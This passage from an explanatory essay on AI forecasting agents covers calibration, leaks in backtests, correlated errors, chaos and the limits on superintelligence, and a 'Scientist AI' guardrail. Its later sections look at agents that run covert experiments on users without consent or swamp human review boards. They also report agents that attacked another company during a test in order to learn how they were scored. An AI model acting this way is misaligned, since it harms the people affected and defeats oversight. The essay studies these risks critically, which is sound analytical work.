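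*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) gives an example of an agent misjudging options that it chose itself. A leading model selected 87 unsolved geometry problems and put its chance of solving each at 62% on average. That implies about 54 solutions, but it solved nine. Choosing the problems that looked easiest would have inflated its estimates, but the results don't show how much of the error came from that choice and how much from ordinary overconfidence. The estimates were still of some use for ranking, since the model gave a solved problem a higher chance than an unsolved one 71% of the time.

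### Tests that leak the answer

Developers often backtest a forecasting agent by asking it about past events while withholding later information. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways this information can leak into the test.

A forecaster can sometimes infer the answer to a backtest question from the fact that it has already been resolved. For example, a 2021 question asks whether Queen Elizabeth will live to be 100. If a developer uses it in a 2025 backtest, the answer must be no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known set, and at least 10% in another, needed no forecasting for similar reasons.

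Search engines can also leak information from after the date to which a search is restricted. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and limited results to before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, presumably because the pandemic had raised its ranking. A model's training data may also include events after its official cutoff. GPT-4o denied knowledge of a November 2023 meeting between Biden and Xi until the researchers told it that its cutoff was that month.

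Leaks can hide overconfidence as well as exaggerate accuracy. Suppose an agent gives each of 100 events a 90% chance. It has already seen the outcomes of 50 of them and gets all 50 right, but it gets only 40 of the other 50 right. Its record of 90 out of 100 looks perfectly calibrated, but when it gives 90% on new questions, it is right only 80% of the time.

Not every test shows such an advantage. In Li and colleagues' test, four Claude models did slightly worse on events from before their cutoffs than on later ones. However, the questions differed between the two periods, and the models could not search, so answers could not leak in that way, which is one of the main ones.

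### Many questions, one event

A long list of questions can contain very few independent tests. Suppose a hundred questions about next year's policies all depend on an election that two parties, A and B, are equally likely to win. Each policy has a 90% chance of passing if A wins and a 10% chance if B wins. An honest forecaster says 50% every time and gets a Brier score of 0.25. A forecaster who gambles on A winning says 90% every time and scores 0.09 if A wins and 0.73 if B wins, an average of 0.41.

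The overconfident agent is the worse forecaster, but it has an even chance of winning by a wide margin. If a benchmark compares many agents, with some leaning towards A and others towards B, one of the overconfident agents is likely to come top. Developers and customers then choose that agent because of its rank. Paleka and colleagues call this a winner's curse, and quote the winner of a 2022 human forecasting contest, who admitted trying to maximise the chance of winning rather than the accuracy of each answer.

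Paleka and colleagues don't claim that current AI systems gamble like this, and they doubt that the models are consistent enough to. But a model that absorbed one party's optimism from its training data would make the same bet without intending to. Adding more questions about the same year doesn't help much, so the researchers recommend testing agents on several separate periods, each with its own starting date.

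### From months to decades

An agent's track record usually covers forecasts over weeks or months, but people may ask it about decades. Suppose a political arrangement has a 2% chance of breaking down each month. It will survive three months 94% of the time, so an agent that says 94% on every three-month question will be well calibrated. Over ten years the chance of survival is only 9%. An agent that has learned from short questions that things mostly stay the same, but not how fast the chance of survival falls, would badly overestimate the ten-year chance.

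Metaculus tells its own bots that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo, since the world changes slowly most of the time. It also asks them how much time is left before the question is settled. The advice is sensible for questions that will be settled within months, but the bots' success on those is no evidence that they would give the status quo the right weight on ten-year questions.

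Training has a similar limitation. If developers train a model on past events in random order, it may learn the result of an election before it has to predict the primaries. Sorting the events by date avoids this, but Paleka and colleagues point out that the model then always knows about everything up to the previous event, so it only learns to predict a short way ahead.

### A hundred copies of one forecaster

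A user might ask the same agent a hundred times and take comfort when the answers agree. The formula for the variance of an average, given earlier, shows how little this may be worth. If every pair of forecasters has errors with a correlation of ρ, then

equivalent number of independent forecasters = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With a correlation of 0.6, a hundred copies are equivalent to 100 ÷ 60.4, or about 1.66, independent forecasts. Adding more copies can never raise that number above 1/0.6, or about 1.67. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives a similar limit for panels of language models that judge other models' answers.

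Treating copies of a forecasting agent as independent leads to overconfidence. Suppose an event seemed 50% likely before anyone investigated, and two forecasters with separate evidence each arrive at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. Their combined evidence gives odds of 16 to 1, or 94%. A hundred such forecasters would justify near certainty. But in a simple model with normally distributed errors, a hundred copies that each arrive at 80% justify only about 91% if their errors have a correlation of 0.6.

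*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) uses estimates of quantities from 15 small models to separate random error from shared error. The random differences between copies of one model were independent, so averaging removes them. But the models' average errors on each question correlated at about 0.65 between models, even after the researchers limited the influence of extreme cases. Errors were not noticeably more alike within a model family than across families, so switching supplier may not help much.

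Li and colleagues found a correlation of 0.62 between models' squared errors on events after the training cutoffs. As with the correlation between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini described earlier, part of this figure comes from the outcomes rather than from shared mistakes. Still, combining forecasts from several runs or bots brings only modest gains in practice. When Alur and colleagues averaged ten runs of their agent, its Brier score fell only from 0.1182 to 0.1140. In Metaculus's spring tournament, the best bot on its own scored 4.5 points below the professionals, and teams of two to ten bots scored about 2 points below them.

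Forecasters made shared errors before language models existed. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) examines the Covid forecast that US health authorities published by combining many research groups' models. Its error was 34% below that of a simple baseline. It would have been far more accurate if the models' errors had been independent and unbiased, but groups that used similar data and methods made similar mistakes. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) found on 113 Metaculus questions that it helps to combine forecasters that are both accurate and different.

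### What a fluent explanation adds

An agent usually explains its forecast, and the explanation may be more persuasive than it should be. A forecast that cites 200 sources looks thorough, but many of them may repeat one news agency's report. Xu and colleagues warn against treating a long rationale as a sign of a good forecast. De Neufville, who works with such agents, finds that they are sometimes too confident in their own reasoning, and a user who sees only the finished argument is unlikely to notice.

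A forecast may also convey less doubt in words than in numbers. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) tested how well models put probabilities into ordinary language. GPT-5.4 was nearly perfect at describing how likely an event was, scoring 0.96, but no model scored above 0.40 at describing how uncertain such an estimate was. A reader might therefore learn that a reform will "probably" succeed without learning that the estimate rests on only three past cases.

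People act on stated probabilities even when given no rationale for them. In the randomised voting game described earlier, the stated chance of winning affected how many players paid to vote.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) looked for signs that forecasters rely on AI outside the laboratory. It compared the human crowd's forecasts on 179 Metaculus questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022, using forecasts from just before the launch and from February 2023 onwards. If people had begun to copy language models, the crowd should have moved towards the models' answers by more than the eventual outcomes would explain. The crowd moved about 2% of the way, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

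This is weak evidence that people resist AI forecasts, because the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size. Metaculus users are also unusually skilled, and few of them could have been using a chatbot within three months of the launch. A stronger test would give one group an overconfident forecast as a bare number and another group the same number with a fluent rationale, then measure how much money each group would bet on it.

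### Do the remedies work?

The most direct remedy is to change the reward. *Narrow Decision Models* describes a simple version that subtracts the model's stated probability for an answer from the usual reward of 1 or 0. In the 60% example, a model that answers yes with probability 0.9 receives an average reward of 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3 for yes and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 for no, so training makes it answer yes less often. When its probability of answering yes reaches 0.6, both rewards average zero and training stops lowering it.

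Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained a language model with rewards based on five proper scoring rules. The model wrote eight forecasts for each of 7,076 past questions, and training made it more likely to produce those that scored above the group's average. On 965 other questions, the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened fell from 11 percentage points to 4.3 with a logarithmic rule and 5.7 with the Brier score. A rule that concentrates on forecasts near 50% reduced the gap only to 9.5.

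This is good evidence that the method can work, although several of the researchers work for the company whose software produced the questions. The training improved the model's ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones much less. The chance that it rated a random event that happened as more likely than a random event that didn't happen rose from 72% to 75% at best. The evidence is also limited to questions with horizons of 7 to 90 days.

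Correcting the forecast probabilities afterwards takes fewer resources but is less dependable. When Alur and colleagues fitted their correction to questions from the same benchmark, it improved the Brier score by 0.0069. Fitting it to a different set of questions gave only about half that improvement. As we saw, a correction of this type made GPT-5.1's forecasts worse.

Another approach is to look for contradictions. An agent that gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 45% chance of winning by at least five must have at least one of those probabilities wrong. Yuan and colleagues had a model generate related questions for each question, including its opposite and broader and narrower versions. They then trained a small model to read all the forecasts and their reasoning and revise the forecasts together. The table compares this with simpler methods on questions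 from mid-2026, and a minus sign means an improvement.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in contradictions between forecasts that should add up to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | −86% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% |
| Smallest change that removes all contradictions | −2.8% | −100% |
| Shrinking by a standard formula | −0.9% | −3% |
| Sharpening (Platt scaling) | +1.7% | +28% |
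| Untrained model asked to reconcile the forecasts | +4.0% | −100% |

The last row shows that an agent can remove every contradiction from its forecasts and still become less accurate. Good forecasts must be consistent, but consistency is far from enough. An agent that gives a reform a 99% chance of success and a 1% chance of failure passes the consistency check whether or not the reform succeeds. Most of the best method's advantage came from the reasoning, without which its improvement in the Brier score fell from 9.3% to 2.7%.

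An agent could also decline to answer when it is unsure, but how well this works depends on how well it can judge its own uncertainty. The model that attempted 87 geometry problems gave 42 of them a 50% to 59% chance of success, and solved two of those. If it had skipped all 42, it would have solved seven of the remaining 45, or 16%, with an average predicted chance of about 70%. Skipping them would have saved a lot of effort, but the gap between its average prediction and its success rate would have grown slightly, from about 51 percentage points to 55.

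### Where nobody can check

All this evidence comes from questions whose outcomes are known. Without outcomes, we can't compute a proper score or fit a correction to past forecasts. Rare events would require far more outcomes than we have. If an agent gives each of many disasters a one-in-a-thousand chance, about 3,000 independent cases would have to pass without a disaster before anyone could say with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher, and history doesn't contain that many independent chances of a war between great powers.

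Forecasts for 2050 may be about common events, but their outcomes will be known too late to correct the agent that made them. Developers can only assume that a correction that works over 90 days also works over 25 years. The *LEAP* results suggest that some methods become more overconfident as the horizon lengthens, so longer forecasts may need a larger correction, and nobody knows how much larger.

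Consistency checks don't need outcomes, and neither does shrinking, but shrinking needs an assumption about how much the true values vary. A user can also allow for the possibility that the agent's whole argument is mistaken. Suppose it puts the risk of a disaster at 0.1%, and the user thinks there is a 5% chance that its reasoning is unsound, in which case the risk would be 2%. The overall risk is then

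0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 2% = 0.195%,

nearly twice the agent's figure. More than half of it comes from the possibility that the agent is wrong. No record exists from which to measure that 5%, so the user has to choose it by judgment, and a slightly different choice could change the decision.

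## Does unpredictability limit what a highly capable agent could do?

A more intelligent agent might overcome many of the limits on today's forecasts, but Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that it could never overcome some of them. They imagine a superintelligence that has unlimited thinking power but still has to obey the laws of physics, and claim that even this system couldn't predict some things people care about, including part of what human brains do.

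Heninger and Johnson's argument relies on chaos. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially, so a forecast based on slightly inaccurate measurements soon becomes useless. Weather is the classic example. According to them, after about ten days a detailed simulation predicts the weather worse than historical averages do. Quantum physics rules out perfect measurement, so better reasoning can't remove the uncertainty that chaos amplifies.

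### Twelve bounces

Heninger (2023) analyzes a simplified game of pinball in which a ball moves without friction between three round disks, each with a radius of 2 cm and at least 5 cm from the next.

Compare two possible paths for the ball that run parallel, a tiny distance *d* apart. They meet the curved edge of a disk at slightly different points, where the surface faces directions that differ by at least *d*/*R*, where *R* is the disk's radius. Bouncing doubles this difference. After the ball has travelled the distance *L* to the next disk, the two paths are therefore at least this far apart:

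(2*L*/*R*) × *d* = (2 × 5 ÷ 2) × *d* = 5*d*.

An atom is about 10⁻¹⁰ metres wide. After 12 bounces, an uncertainty of that size grows by a factor of 5¹², to 2.4 cm. This is more than a disk's radius, so a ball that should hit the centre of a disk might miss the disk altogether.

Better equipment doesn't help much. With a machine that places the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre, we can forecast about three bounces. Making the machine a million times more precise adds only about nine more.

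Heninger and Johnson say that some things remain predictable despite chaos. Nobody can predict whether it will rain on a particular day next year, but climate records show how often it rains at that time of year. They add that in more complicated kinds of chaos, even such frequencies can change unpredictably.

### From pinball to societies

The pinball calculation is sound, but the inference from disks to people is much weaker. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023), from the research group that published both arguments, reports good evidence of chaos in single neurons and small networks of them, but ambiguous evidence for whole brains. The group admits it has little expertise on societies. Its clearest social example is traffic, which can flow chaotically. It is sceptical of similar claims about financial markets, where chaos is hard to distinguish from noise and traders would exploit any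 pattern until it disappeared.

Proof that societies are chaotic would not show how far ahead anyone can predict them, because that depends on how fast errors grow. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) notes that the slow movement of rock inside the Earth may be chaotic, but probably over 100,000 years or more, which hardly restricts the forecasts people need. Measurements a thousand times as precise would extend a social forecast by about ten months if its errors doubled every month, and by about a century if they doubled every ten years. AI Impacts puts the timescale for chaos in neurons at under a second, but this doesn't carry over to societies, because people whose neurons fire unpredictably can still keep predictable routines, such as going to work on Monday.

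Some social processes correct errors instead of amplifying them. For example, a shortage raises prices, which attracts new suppliers. Others, such as the success of songs when listeners copy one another, are unpredictable without being chaotic. Heninger and Johnson are probably right that there is a limit to how well some social outcomes can be predicted, but the pinball example doesn't show where that limit is.

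The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* attributes a similarly modest view to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. He accepts that a powerful AI might give an accurate range of probabilities for an outcome in a complex system, but thinks that for some problems the range will never become much narrower. An article in The Conversation goes further, arguing that physical unpredictability will eventually stop any growing intelligence from improving its predictions, so there is no risk of a runaway AI. The conclusion about risk doesn't follow, because the limit could be far above human ability.

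### Plans that avoid the unpredictable part

Heninger concludes that an agent can't perform consistently well where it can't predict what will happen. Critics reply that people do perform consistently well at pinball. Heninger himself explains that experts do this by keeping the ball away from the chaotic part of the table. They catch it with the flippers and hit it up a ramp that scores points and returns the ball to them.

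If a player makes this shot 99% of the time, an average run lasts 99 successful shots. At 99.9%, it lasts 999. The second player scores about ten times as much, although neither could predict a ball's path after 12 bounces between the disks. A farmer who can't predict next summer's rain can still install irrigation, and a capable agent can likewise look for plans that work however the unpredictable part turns out.

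Critics also object that the same argument would have ruled out human achievements such as reaching the Moon, since chaos limits people too. To conclude that chaos would stop an AI from outdoing humanity, one would have to show that people have already found nearly all the useful regularities in the world, or that every way of outdoing them depends on something unpredictable, and nobody has shown either.

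AI Impacts accepts part of this reply. It discusses Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman's argument that intelligence matters less for long-term goals, because detailed forecasts fail and everyone has to use rules of thumb. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts answers that leaders may need other qualities, such as charisma, that partly trade off against intelligence. It also doubts Barak and Edelman's conclusion that people with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence.

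An agent may not need a large advantage, either. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern argues that small advantages in intelligence can bring disproportionate returns, in response to the related argument that AI will stay weak because harder problems need steeply more computing. For example, someone with a 55% chance of winning each round of a contest has about an 84% chance of winning a majority of 101 rounds.

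### Steering instead of forecasting

An agent that can act repeatedly can handle chaos even better, because it can correct errors as they appear. For example, if a random shock pushes a process up or down at every step, typically by 1, the shocks partly cancel, so after *n* steps the process is typically √*n* from where it started, or 10 after 100 steps. If an agent sees each shock and cancels it before the next one, the process stays about 1 from where it started, even after a million steps, without the agent having to predict any of the shocks.

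An agent also doesn't have to know the exact effect of its corrections. If each correction removes only half the deviation, the process is typically off by 1/√(1 − 0.5²), or about 1.15, times the typical size of one step's random shock.

Fast reactions can replace a forecast that is impossible to make. If a person chooses rock, paper or scissors by rolling a die, no opponent, however intelligent, can expect to win more than a third of the rounds by predicting the choice. But a robot with a high-speed camera can win every round by reacting while the person's hand is still taking shape.

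Steering also works in chaotic systems, but AI Impacts points out that corrections must come before the errors grow too large. The table shows how far off the process typically is when corrections come late.

| When a correction takes effect | Shocks only add up | Errors also double at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Before the next step | 1 | 1 |
| Four steps later | 2.2 | 18 |
| Nine steps later | 3.2 | 590 |
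| Never (after 100 steps) | 10 | 7 × 10²⁹ |

These figures assume that the agent allows for its earlier corrections that have not yet taken effect. If it ignores them and at every step cancels the whole deviation it saw two steps earlier, the process swings back and forth, and the swings grow by about 15% per step. People make this mistake in the shower when they keep turning up the heat because the hot water hasn't arrived yet. Delays in social policy can be much longer. A government that changes how schools teach reading may wait ten years to see the effect on exam results, and may change the method twice more in the meantime.

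Steering also fails when a single error is irreversible. Suppose the shocks follow a bell curve and any deviation of more than three standard deviations in one direction starts a war. Even if the agent cancels every shock right after it occurs, the chance of war is about one in 740 at each step, or 13% over 100 steps and 74% over 1,000.

Opponents who adapt cause a different problem from random shocks, which partly cancel. An opponent can push in the same direction every time, so an uncorrected process would be off by 100, instead of 10, after 100 steps. Opponents can also learn what the agent measures and falsify it, or act just after it has checked. Such opposition can help people as well as harm them. If people can watch what an agent does and respond quickly, they may be able to counter it without being as intelligent as it is.

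### What else limits the returns to intelligence?

Steering takes time, because an agent has to wait and see what its last action did. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay, puts this kind of delay first among the things that could hold back a very intelligent AI. Dario Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic. He borrows an idea from economics, that adding more of one input helps little when another is in short supply. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring pilots. He lists five things that intelligence might have to wait for or work around:

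- the speed of the outside world, including cells, machines and people
- missing data
- complexity that nobody can untangle, including chaos
- laws, customs and the need to avoid harming people
- the laws of physics.

Experiments on people are especially slow. Amodei notes that they often take years, or decades if they measure long-term outcomes, and that researchers often need the result of one before they can design the next. Suppose that finding a good job-training programme takes five two-year trials in a row, each followed by a year of analysis. The search would take 15 years, or ten if an AI did the analysis instantly. Running all five trials at once would cut the ten years to two, but none of the trials could build on the others.

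Amodei expects intelligence to loosen many of these limits over time. An AI might invent a laboratory test that replaces an animal experiment, or find ways to make clinical trials cheaper. Some critics think he still gives the limits too much weight. AI could put far more thought into getting around a bottleneck than people ever have, they argue, so nobody can be confident that it is unavoidable. This seems more plausible for biology than for social policy. A cell culture can sometimes replace an animal, but there is no obvious substitute for waiting to see whether a training programme's graduates still have jobs ten years later. An agent could use early signs, such as graduates' earnings after six months, but it would need long records from older programmes to know how well those signs predict later employment.

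Amodei is also cautious about economies, which he suspects are a bit like chaotic systems that people have to manage in a mostly decentralised way. He notes the economist Erik Brynjolfsson's counterargument that companies such as Walmart and Uber may now have enough centralised data to understand consumers better than any decentralised process could.

### Acting too soon, or testing without asking

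An agent that ignores these limits may act on a bad forecast at a scale no human adviser could match. If each of 1,000 mayors has an independent 30% chance of choosing a harmful programme, about 300 will do so, and almost certainly no more than 350. If they all instead follow one agent that is wrong 10% of the time, the expected number of harmed towns falls to 100, but there is a 10% chance that all 1,000 will be harmed. The agent's advice is better on average, but its mistakes are much harder to recover from because no town is left without the programme for comparison.

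An agent that understands the limits of its predictions poses the opposite risk, that it might experiment on people without asking them. An overconfident agent may see no value in a test, so correcting its overconfidence gives it more reason to run one. It also has reasons not to ask for consent, because asking takes time, some people will refuse, and those who agree may behave differently because they know about the test.

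Such experiments could be hard to notice. An agent that advises ten million people could detect a rise from 50% to 51% in how often an outcome occurs by wording its advice slightly differently for about 39,000 of them and comparing them with another 39,000. The two groups together would be less than 1% of its users.

An agent with a reason to experiment might still not do it. Amodei assumes that an AI with good values would not want to break laws or harm people, and such an agent would presumably ask permission first. But agents have already broken rules in a case that involved computer systems. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, reported in August 2026 that agents that attacked another company during a test seemed mainly to be trying to learn how they were scored.

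### Small steps and human approval

Requiring an agent to act in stages and prefer actions that people can reverse can limit the damage from a bad forecast, because the agent can correct its course between stages. This again works less well when harm is slow to appear. If a programme starts with 100 people, adds a group ten times as large each year, and causes a harm that takes two years to appear, the third group of 10,000 will be starting just as the first 100 show signs of it. Small stages also can't reveal effects that arise only when everyone takes part, such as a rise in rents. And some actions are harder to reverse than they look. For example, reopening a hospital doesn't bring back the staff who left when it closed.

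Staging does not prevent secret experiments, because every stage is itself an experiment on the people in it. To prevent them, a developer could require people to approve each test before an agent runs it, as ethics boards do for university research. But an agent could easily overwhelm such a board. If it proposed 1,000 tests a day and each took ten minutes to review, the board would need about 21 full-time reviewers. If 1% of the tests were harmful and the reviewers caught 90% of those, one harmful test would still get through each day on average. Reviewers might also have to rely on the agent's own description of each test, and their approval is not the same as consent from the people the test affects.

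A rule that requires review only for tests could make matters worse, because an agent could avoid review by giving a new programme to everybody at once, which is riskier and teaches it less. The rule would have to apply equally to untested changes. But an agent that advises millions of people changes its advice all the time, and somebody would have to decide which changes are large enough to need review.

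### An AI that predicts but doesn't act

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a more radical solution, which is to build a system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals in the world. Their "Scientist AI" would have two parts. One generates theories that could explain the data and gives each a weight, which is

how probable the theory makes the data × how simple the theory is.

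A theory is simple here if it takes few bits to write down, and each extra bit halves its weight. The other part answers questions by approximating the weighted average of all the theories' predictions.

Averaging across theories protects against one source of overconfidence. Suppose two theories have equal weight, and one gives an action a 1% chance of causing serious harm while the other gives it 41%. The average is 21%. Bengio and colleagues point out that ordinary training lets a model settle on either theory, so it might report 1%. They suggest using a Scientist AI as a guardrail that blocks an agent's action if the estimated risk is above a limit, with a stricter limit when the estimate is uncertain. With a limit of 5%, a guardrail using the average would block this action.

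A Scientist AI could also help with experiments without running any. It would work out which test best distinguishes the competing theories, and people would decide whether to run that test. To avoid self-fulfilling forecasts, it could make predictions for an imagined world in which it has no influence, though this has the drawback described earlier.

Nobody has shown that the design works at scale. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have tried the methods only on specialised theories short enough for a fairly small network to generate. They argue that the system would approach the correct probabilities as its computing power grew, but a real system has limited computing power and could miss the best theory entirely. They compare the search to looking for all the world's mountains with poor eyesight and an altimeter. As a partial remedy, they suggest giving the system every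 theory that human scientists have proposed.

A guardrail also has to judge many actions. If it allows 10,000 actions that each have a 0.1% chance of causing serious harm, about ten of them can be expected to do so. And a user could turn a Scientist AI into something like an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal, carrying that action out and reporting the result.

The preference for simple theories creates another problem for causal questions. In the earlier tutoring example, the theory that tutoring works and the theory that only motivation matters fitted the records equally well. If the second takes ten more bits to write down, it starts with 1/1,024 of the first one's weight, and no number of such records will change that ratio. Unless other evidence favoured motivation, the system would assign a 99.9% probability to the theory that tutoring works. Bengio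 and colleagues say it is an open question how to choose the language theories are written in, and a different language might remove the ten-bit difference or reverse it.

An experiment would help, but perhaps not enough. Suppose the town randomly sends 10 of 20 pupils to tutoring, and 5 in each group pass. That result is about 87 times as probable if only motivation matters as it is if tutoring works, yet the system would still assign a 92% probability to tutoring working. A second experiment with the same result would lower this to 12%, but people would have to agree to run it when the system's estimate was already 92%.
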